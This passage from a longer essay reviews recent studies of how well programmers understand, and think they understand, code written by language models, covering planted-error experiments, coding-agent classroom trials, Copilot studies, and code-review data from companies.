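A programmer can read every line of code that a language model writes for her, even though the model's own calculations are hard to follow. Researchers have recently begun to test how well programmers understand such code. To show an illusion of understanding, an experiment also has to measure how well the programmers think they understand it.

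### Looking for planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared code that people wrote themselves, code they produced with a chatbot, and code they first saw when they had to check it. Each of the 35 participants worked with one short program of each kind. Because everyone goes through all three conditions in this crossover design, differences in skill between people can't explain differences between the conditions. The participants were students, university staff and professional developers, and all of them knew at least the basics of the Java programming language.

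The programs were small. One removed the last line break from a piece of text, one turned a percentage into a grade, and one calculated an invoice from the customer type and order size. The researchers varied which program went with which condition, so that the easiest program was not always the one participants wrote themselves. Participants read each task before they learned whether they could use the chatbot, and they didn't know the study was about understanding. They could submit a program only once it passed the researchers' tests.

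Participants then got their two programs back with four errors planted in each, along with the unseen program, which contained five. An error in the grade program, for example, might change "at least 90 percent" to "more than 90 percent", so that a student with exactly 90 percent gets a lower grade. Participants could see the task description next to the code, but had to find the errors by reading, without other tools.

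| | Self-written | Produced with the chatbot | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Average time for the whole search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Modelled time per error | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The last row comes from a statistical model that allows for the task, the order and people's experience, and that gives less weight to a few very slow searches. By this measure, unseen code took about 2.7 times as long per error as self-written code. (Oertel and colleagues call this "268% longer" and reverse the two kinds of code, but 87.2 seconds is 268 percent of 32.5, not 268 percent more.)

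The difference between people's own code and the chatbot's code is less certain. People needed about 22 percent less time per error in their own code, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 38 percent.

The chatbot also cut the average time needed to produce a program from 24 minutes and 41 seconds to 14 minutes and 31 seconds. People then spent half a minute longer looking for errors in the chatbot programs than in their own, but they still missed 28 of the 140 planted errors, compared with 16 of 140 in their own programs. One missed error in a program that sends out invoices, for example, could do enough harm to outweigh the time saved.

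### What planted errors measure

Planted errors are a convenient test of understanding because an experimenter can put similar ones in almost any program, whoever wrote it, and score the answers without judging written explanations.

Memory can also help people on the test, because they can notice a changed line without thinking about what it does. Participants said they found errors because they remembered the original code in 59.3 percent of the cases where they found one in self-written code, and in 34.3 percent of the cases where they found one in the chatbot's code.

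By a rough calculation, most of the difference in errors found between self-written code and code from the chatbot may come from memory. Self-written code contained about 140 errors, of which people remembered about 74 and found 124. If they found all the errors they remembered, they also found about 50 of the other 66, or 76 percent. The same calculation for the chatbot's code gives about 72 percent. The difference still matters, because a programmer who remembers her code can also repair it faster, though her memory will fade. The errors that people remembered may also have been easier to find, which would make the two percentages hard to compare.

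Finding an error also differs from predicting the effect of a change. Someone looking for errors has to notice that "more than 90" contradicts the description. Someone answering a what-if question is told about the change and has to work out which students would get a different grade. The same person could fail the first test through inattention and pass the second easily. In a large program, she is more likely to pass the first and fail the second, because a change that looks harmless in one part can cause trouble in another part she never opened.

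The experiment came close to measuring calibration. Participants decided when to stop looking for errors, so those who missed some had stopped because they thought they were done, or at least had had enough. Asking them how many errors they thought they had missed would have shown whether they knew.

### How people rated their own understanding

After programming and before searching for errors, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each of the two programs they had produced. The table shows how many of the 33 people with usable ratings chose each number.

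| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 24 |
| Produced with the chatbot | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

Eighteen people rated both programs the same, 12 rated their own higher, and 3 rated the chatbot's higher. As a group, they then did worse on the chatbot's code, which might suggest that more than half of them had overlooked a gap in their understanding.

The data don't establish that conclusion. Someone who gave both programs a 5 may have felt a difference too small for the scale to record. The group's results also don't show how those 18 people did. Perhaps they searched both programs equally well, and the 12 who had rated their own program higher accounted for most of the group's difference.

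The ratings did partly predict how quickly people dealt with errors. For each additional point they had given a program, people took about 20 percent less time per error, after adjusting for who wrote the code and for general coding ability. Oertel and colleagues conclude that developers are aware of how well they understand their code. However, the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 35 percent, and only six of the 66 ratings were below 4, so the estimate depends heavily on a few people.

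Ratings can also be in the right order and still be too high. Suppose a man rates his understanding of his own program at 5 and of the chatbot's program at 4, and later finds errors faster in his own. He has ranked them correctly, but if he finds only two of the four errors in the chatbot's program, the 4 looks too high. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people understand or remember generated code less well, but it can't show whether they overrate their understanding of it.

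In interviews at the end, all the participants said they generally understand generated code less well than code they write. By then the researchers had told them what the study was about and which errors they had missed, so their answers don't show what they would have said beforehand. One participant said the unseen program was easier than the generated one because a human had written it, although a language model had written both.

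Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary work. Each program was a single method, and some participants expected the difference to grow in larger programs. The chatbot was also weak, running on the researchers' own equipment with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed in all ten trials. Participants therefore had to examine and correct its code, which probably helped them understand it. A stronger model would give them less reason to examine the code, but it might also write code closer to what they expect, which would be easier to understand.

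### Students who worked with a coding agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The agent changed the students' code directly. The chatbot gave only short, general examples, so students had to adapt them or write the code themselves. The game was a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, in which each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

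Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered multiple-choice questions about their own code without looking at it, except for short extracts in some questions. The table shows the average scores.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
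| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

When students who had used the agent tried to tell their own code from an equivalent version, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were worse than the comparison group at saying what a piece of code was for, but answered what-if questions about as well.

One what-if question was about the line of text that shows whose turn it is. The program finds this line by its label, which might be "status". If someone renamed the label on the page and changed nothing else, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense, the program would keep looking for the old name and the text would never update.

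Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves. Another likely reason is that the questions included the relevant code extract. Someone with a general knowledge of web pages could answer from the extract without knowing the rest of their program, and the two groups had scored similarly on an earlier web programming quiz. The result therefore doesn't show that students could have predicted the effects of a change when those effects depend on code they weren't shown, as in the card-payment program. Each student also got only three such questions, and the data are consistent with a real difference of up to about 17 percentage points in either direction.

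In a final task, students had to extend their game without the agent, for instance by adding a reset button. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers' analysis, students who had used the agent started from a better program but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The students also rated how much they agreed with "I understand how my code works." Those who had used the agent reported weaker understanding. Across both groups, these ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores on the questions. Students' ratings of how easily they could add features accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they extended the game. This is evidence against a large illusion, since students who understood less tended to report weaker understanding.

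Some of the agreement between ratings and scores may come only from the difference between the tools. If students with the agent rated themselves lower and also scored lower, ratings and scores would correlate even if no student could tell how her understanding compared with that of others using the same tool. As in the experiment with planted errors, ratings can also correlate with scores and still be too high at every score level.

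Students preferred the agent anyway. One of them rarely reviewed its changes, despite knowing this would be "detrimental in the long run". Someone like this has cognitive debt but no illusion of understanding, so telling her she doesn't understand the code would give her no new information.

### Changing or learning code that someone else wrote

Much programming is changing existing software. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. The students had up to 30 minutes to work on one feature without AI, then up to 30 minutes to work on a second with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor and answers questions in a chat.

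With Copilot, the students' code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their understanding of the application did not improve. They scored 7.27 out of 15 points after using Copilot and 7.86 before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better by the second round. That should have raised their scores, unless they were getting tired.

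Two of the eight questions in each round asked how the application would behave without a certain block of code. Students got 57 percent of the points for these questions without Copilot and 50 percent with it, but the difference was again not significant. Those whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to do worse on these questions the second time (a correlation of −0.57). One student passed nine tests and got none of the four points. Qiao and colleagues examined five such correlations, and this one was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

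In a survey at the end, 10 of the 15 students said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application. This fits their scores and suggests that most of them did not assume they understood the program just because a feature worked. However, the survey asked them to compare two ways of working, so it can't show whether they had expected to score higher than they did. The researchers also did not report how sure students were of their answers.

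In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) also studied people changing unfamiliar software. According to Oertel and colleagues, the 21 developers showed no major difference in understanding, on average, with and without AI. But results varied between developers. Those who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled with questions about the code and with new tasks.

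*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment on how well programmers understood a new tool. According to DevClass (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers worked on two programming tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz. Anthropic, the AI company that sponsored the research, reports that the group with AI scored 50 percent on average and the group without it scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, and the AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

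The quiz measured what people had learned about the Trio library, not whether they understood a particular program. An engineer could know Trio well and still not know how a colleague's program uses it.

These experiments found that people understood less when AI replaced work that would have taught them something, such as writing their own game or learning a library. They found little or no difference when people were changing a large program that someone else had written. That makes sense, because most of the code was unfamiliar with or without AI, and half an hour is a short time to learn it. But the two studies that found no difference had only 15 and 21 participants, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

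### Working habits that go with better understanding

People used the same tool very differently, and in several experiments their habits correlated with how much they understood. In the search for planted errors, people took longer if the chatbot had written more of their final program, or if they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts instead of putting the problem in their own words. The effect was strongest when both were true. Oertel and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs confirmation.

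The students who built a game with an agent showed a similar pattern. The seven who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions about their code. The six who sometimes typed their next request without reviewing the last change, which accepted it automatically, averaged 62 percent. A student could belong to both groups. The file-by-file reviewers had also done better on the earlier quiz, 71 percent against 60, so they may have been better programmers already. Balepur and colleagues found the same tendency after adjusting for quiz scores. Even the file-by-file reviewers scored lower on average than the students who had written their own code.

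Asking for an explanation was not associated with better understanding. The six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged 64 percent, the lowest of any group when the researchers sorted students by type of request, though they may have asked because they were already confused. The nine students who used technical terms to say what the code should do averaged 74 percent, but they may have known more to begin with.

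Among the students who used Copilot, those who understood the application better went back from writing code to reading it about 11 times, compared with about twice for the others. They spent 8 percent of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 24 percent for the others. Reading an answer, like reading an expert's explanation of a lock, can feel like understanding even if the reader doesn't connect it to anything.

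Making mistakes may also help people understand code. Engineers who learned Trio without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the main ideas, according to The Decoder. Five of the people who looked for planted errors said they knew where to look because they had made similar mistakes while programming. When an assistant gets the code right the first time, programmers don't get the chance to learn from such mistakes.

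Passing tests is a weaker kind of feedback. A test can show that the code gives the right grade for a score of 95, but not why, or what it would do if the school moved the grade boundary. In the experiment with planted errors, people ran the supplied tests about equally often for self-written and generated code, so they did not use the time they had saved to check more thoroughly. One summed up the process as "tests pass, zap, done", and ten admitted that they had only skimmed the generated code.

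None of these studies assigned habits at random. Better programmers may both review more carefully and understand more. If so, making a weaker programmer click through the files one by one would achieve little. An experimenter could test this by requiring a random half of the participants to review each change and say what it does before accepting it.

Such an experiment would also have to measure confidence, because a habit that improved people's understanding could raise how well they think they understand just as much, or more. Someone who has clicked "accept" for each of forty files may feel that she has reviewed the program thoroughly even if she read very little of it.

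### Misjudging one's speed

The best-known evidence that programmers misjudge their work with AI concerns speed. In 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a trial in which experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew, using AI tools for some tasks but not others. Afterward they believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tasks they did with AI had taken about 19 percent longer.

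In February 2026, METR announced that it was changing the design of this research. Balepur and colleagues note that METR recognizes flaws such as selection bias. For example, developers who dislike working without AI may stay out of a trial or hold back the tasks for which they most want its help. The trial would then underestimate how useful AI is. The tools have also improved a great deal since early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones.

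The developers misjudged how long their tasks took even though they had plenty of experience and had just done the work. The trial shows that people's impressions of working with AI can be badly wrong, which is a reason to measure their understanding instead of asking about it. But it doesn't show that they would overrate that understanding, because a developer can be wrong about how long a task took and still know exactly what would happen if someone changed the code.

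### Predicting a change and stating one's confidence

Testing for the illusion in AI-written code requires recording both what people predict a change will do and how sure they are of each prediction. None of the three experiments that come closest to such a test recorded both.

The students with the coding agent answered what-if questions, but they rated their understanding only once, for the whole program. If a student strongly agreed that she understood her code and then missed one question in three, her rating does not show whether she was sure of her wrong answer. The students with Copilot predicted what would happen if a block of code were removed, but they did not rate their confidence in those predictions. In the search for planted errors, people rated two of their programs but made no predictions.

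One condition in the search for planted errors resembles code review. People read an unseen program line by line and compared it with a description of what it should do, as an engineer does when she reviews a finished change from an agent that she neither wrote nor asked for. They did worst in this condition, and it is the only one in which they never rated their understanding of the code. Since all the ratings concern programs that people had produced themselves, they are probably a poor guide to how reviewers judge their own understanding.

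Researchers could add the missing measurement without much difficulty by asking participants for their confidence as a percentage after each what-if question, then scoring the answers as in the earlier example of the three reviewers. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) lists confidence ratings among the common ways of studying how people understand code.

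The questions would need to cover effects outside the extract on the screen. In a shop's software, one question might be what happens to refunds if someone changes how the program rounds prices. A reviewer who had read only the rounding code would have to know where else the program uses it or admit that she doesn't.

Professional engineers would also have to take part, because students who build a game for course credit have little reason to care what happens to it afterward. An engineer who approves a change to a payment system may have to repair the system at night, so she might read the change more carefully than a student would. But if she has thirty other changes to review that day, she might read it less carefully.

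Finally, some of the engineers would have to review changes written by people, without knowing whether a person or AI wrote them. People overrate their understanding even when AI is not involved, as with Lawson's participants, who could not place the chain on a bicycle. Reviewers may be just as overconfident about a colleague's code, and without this comparison, researchers could not tell whether AI-written code makes the problem worse.

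## Surveys and field reports from teams that review AI-written software

At some companies, AI now writes most of the new code. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. Google has reported that AI writes 75 percent of its new code. Both figures come from companies that sell AI models, and neither measures how closely anyone read the code.

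### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can discuss and approve before it joins the main code. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

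Pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company made up much of the difference with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Only a person's approval, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
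| A review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. If the earlier figures held in early 2025, the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 percent to 32 percent while the total number of changes tripled, so the number without human review grew about ninefold.

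Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written changes less carefully than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to merge after the first review. As the number of pull requests grew, all of them probably got less review, with or without the label.

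Other studies disagree about whether AI-written changes get less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and reports that people typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that the work of four out of five coding agents drew more comments on average than people's work, although it also merged faster.

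All these studies count reviews and comments, which are only indirect signs of attention. An engineer can understand a change fully and approve it without comment, or suggest a better variable name without understanding the rest of the change.

### Why steady revert rates prove little

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work, undoing changes already merged into the main code, fell slightly. The share of pull requests that were merged fell only from 91 to 85 percent. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that reviewers understood what they approved.

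Engineers usually revert a change because something has visibly broken, but code that nobody understands can work for years. In the card-payment program described earlier, the thirty-second wait works, so nobody has a reason to revert it. The reviewer's failure to understand it matters only when a colleague cuts the wait to two seconds and customers pay twice. The team would then revert the colleague's change, and the original change would still count as a success.

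Teams can also repair a fault without reverting anything. Bug fixes per developer grew by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-labelled change, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they call this link coarse. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because it would also hold steady if reviewers had become more lenient.

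The study gives good evidence that people at one company reviewed a smaller share of the code, but it did not measure how well they understood the code or how well they thought they did. It therefore doesn't show that reviewers failed to understand the code. They may have understood it, or the AI may have written it well and the tests may have caught the remaining errors.

### Cognitive debt

Engineers who worry about losing their understanding of code often speak of cognitive debt, by analogy with technical debt, the future work that messy code creates. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes it as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. No single person has to understand the whole system, but the team has to understand enough to change it safely. Writing code gives people at least a partial idea of how it works, which they may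 not get from accepting generated code.

Storey's main example is a student team in an entrepreneurship course. By week eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They may well have overrated their understanding until then, but this is a teacher's recollection of one team, and nobody had asked the students earlier how well they understood their program.

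In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) says a team has cognitive debt when no member can confidently say how the software works or what a change would do to it. This later definition is close to Woodward's criterion for understanding. One warning sign she lists elsewhere is that someone changes the code expecting one result and gets another.

Storey also claims that teams feel they understand their systems better than they do. She relies on research by Shaw and Nave, who found that people who adopt an AI's output with little scrutiny become more confident even when the AI is wrong. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) cites a similar finding that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. In both cases people were overconfident in a result. Neither result shows that people also overrate their understanding of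 how a program works, so Storey's claim about teams is still a hypothesis.

### What engineers and students say

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 sources from February 2025 to September 2026, most of them articles by practitioners. They scored each source on criteria such as expertise and evidence, dropped the weakest, and sorted the rest by theme. The sources describe developers who can't explain code they have merged, and reviewers who approve changes they haven't fully read. Several writers say the problem stays hidden while the tests pass, and appears when somebody has to change the code or deal with a failure. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when no one does.

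The review is a good guide to what worries engineers, but it can't show how common those worries are, and Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately report no frequencies. Their search terms included "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which mostly turn up people who have already noticed a problem. Storey co-wrote the review, and its sources include her own blog posts.

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion among 22 people at a software conference that July. Of the 18 who completed a questionnaire, 12 were academics, and most rated their skill with AI tools as intermediate or lower. Participants broadly agreed that they could accept a low-stakes change without fully understanding it. One would do so if the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage could spread, was limited. Participants wanted thorough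 checks for decisions with serious consequences.

Van Heesch and colleagues add a less deliberate kind of acceptance, which they call fly-by approval. An agent asks for permission so often that people click "yes" as they do on cookie banners. This is the researchers' interpretation of the discussion, and they did not observe how participants approve changes at work.

In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish undergraduates who spent eight weeks building an app in teams. Some pasted a whole layout file into a chatbot, described the change they wanted, and used whatever came back. One student who later wanted to change such code struggled with even its simplest syntax. Others accepted wrong code because they knew too little to spot the mistake, and found out only when the program failed. But some used the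 chatbot's code only after rewriting it until they understood it.

The diaries didn't count towards grades, so students had little reason to make themselves look good. But Ahmad doesn't say how many students fell into each pattern, and didn't test what any of them understood. Students also could record only the mistakes they eventually discovered.

### Ignorance people know about and ignorance they don't

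These reports mostly document engineers who know they don't understand the code they approve. Those engineers are not under the illusion of explanatory depth, at least about that code. They may have accepted their ignorance to save time, and they can read the code more closely when it matters. An engineer who wrongly thinks she understands the code has no reason to do that.

Suppose a company asks 100 reviewers whether they understand the changes they approve, and 30 say no. Any number of the other 70 could be mistaken, and the survey wouldn't detect it. If 50 say no a year later, understanding may have got worse, or 20 people may have discovered gaps they already had, in which case the illusion would have shrunk. Similarly, the articles that Tavantzis and colleagues collected peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey had popularized the term. That peak could reflect growing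 awareness as easily as growing debt.

Surveys can detect an illusion of understanding after it has ended, when someone reports that she thought she understood a program until she had to change it. Such reports resemble the drop in self-rated understanding after people try to explain how a device works. But people who have just failed may misremember how confident they were, and those who haven't yet had to change a program have no such failure to report.

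One person can also have both kinds of ignorance at once. A reviewer may admit that she only skimmed the payment code but feel sure that a mistake in it couldn't cost customers money. That belief is a prediction about what would happen if the code were wrong. If the prediction is false, she based her decision to skim on an understanding she didn't have. She may also admit that she doesn't understand the code but wrongly assume that a colleague does, which is a mistake about the team's knowledge rather than her own.

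Fly-by approval is a different case, because a person who approves a change without thinking may have no opinion about how well she understands it. The silent approvals that He and colleagues counted could include all of these cases.

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed articles by engineers, some of whom propose ways to check whether developers understand the code. One suggests a regular audit in which two engineers try to explain each frequently changed file. Another describes a coding agent that quizzes developers and blocks a change until they can explain it. If teams also recorded how sure people were of each answer, they could measure how well confidence matches understanding on real work. Companies would have to keep the scores out of performance reviews, or engineers would have a reason to hide what they don't know.

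### Tests, monitoring and easy reversal

Some engineers think that a reviewer doesn't have to understand a change if the team can tell whether it works and undo it if it doesn't. Storey mentions the argument that managers have always had to trust work they don't follow in detail. One participant in the focus group thought people could stay responsible for a component without knowing how it worked inside, provided it was well contained and its properties could be measured from outside. Oertel and colleagues report that some of the programmers who searched for planted errors also accepted gaps in their understanding of code that was simple, non-critical or easy to verify.

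Relying on unread code is often reasonable. Engineers use databases and libraries every day without ever having read their code. An online shop can show a new product page to one percent of its customers, watch the sales and error counts, and restore the old page within minutes. If the new page fails, only a few people see it broken, and paying engineers to read every line beforehand might well have cost more.

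The payment program is a much harder case. A test with a simulated bank that always answers within one second would pass even after someone cut the wait to two seconds. A monitor that counts successful payments would show more of them, because each double charge counts as two. Restoring the old wait would stop new double charges but would not refund the earlier ones. One of the practitioners reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues lists payments, logins, data deletion and database migrations as areas where people should keep particularly strong ownership.

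An AI reviewer can catch only the mistakes it doesn't share with the AI that wrote the code. Melo warns that agents with the same model, prompt or background information may make the same errors, so their agreement can give a false impression of reliability. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 changes, and the AI reviewer misses one mistake in ten. If its misses are unrelated to the cause of the mistake, 10 faulty changes get through. But if half the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and 5 of the rest, so 55 get through.

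Somebody also has to decide what to test and monitor. An engineer must think about what would happen if the bank responded slowly before she can write a test for it. The team can then rerun that test after every change, including changes by people who would never have thought of the problem. Tests can therefore spread one person's understanding across a team, but they don't cover situations that nobody considered.

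Participants in the focus group used the word "harness" for the whole set of instructions and checks around an AI, and expected much of the engineering work to move there. One complained that nobody knows how to check the quality of a harness except by looking at its output. Van Heesch and colleagues point out that good output may only mean that the task was easy or the model was capable.
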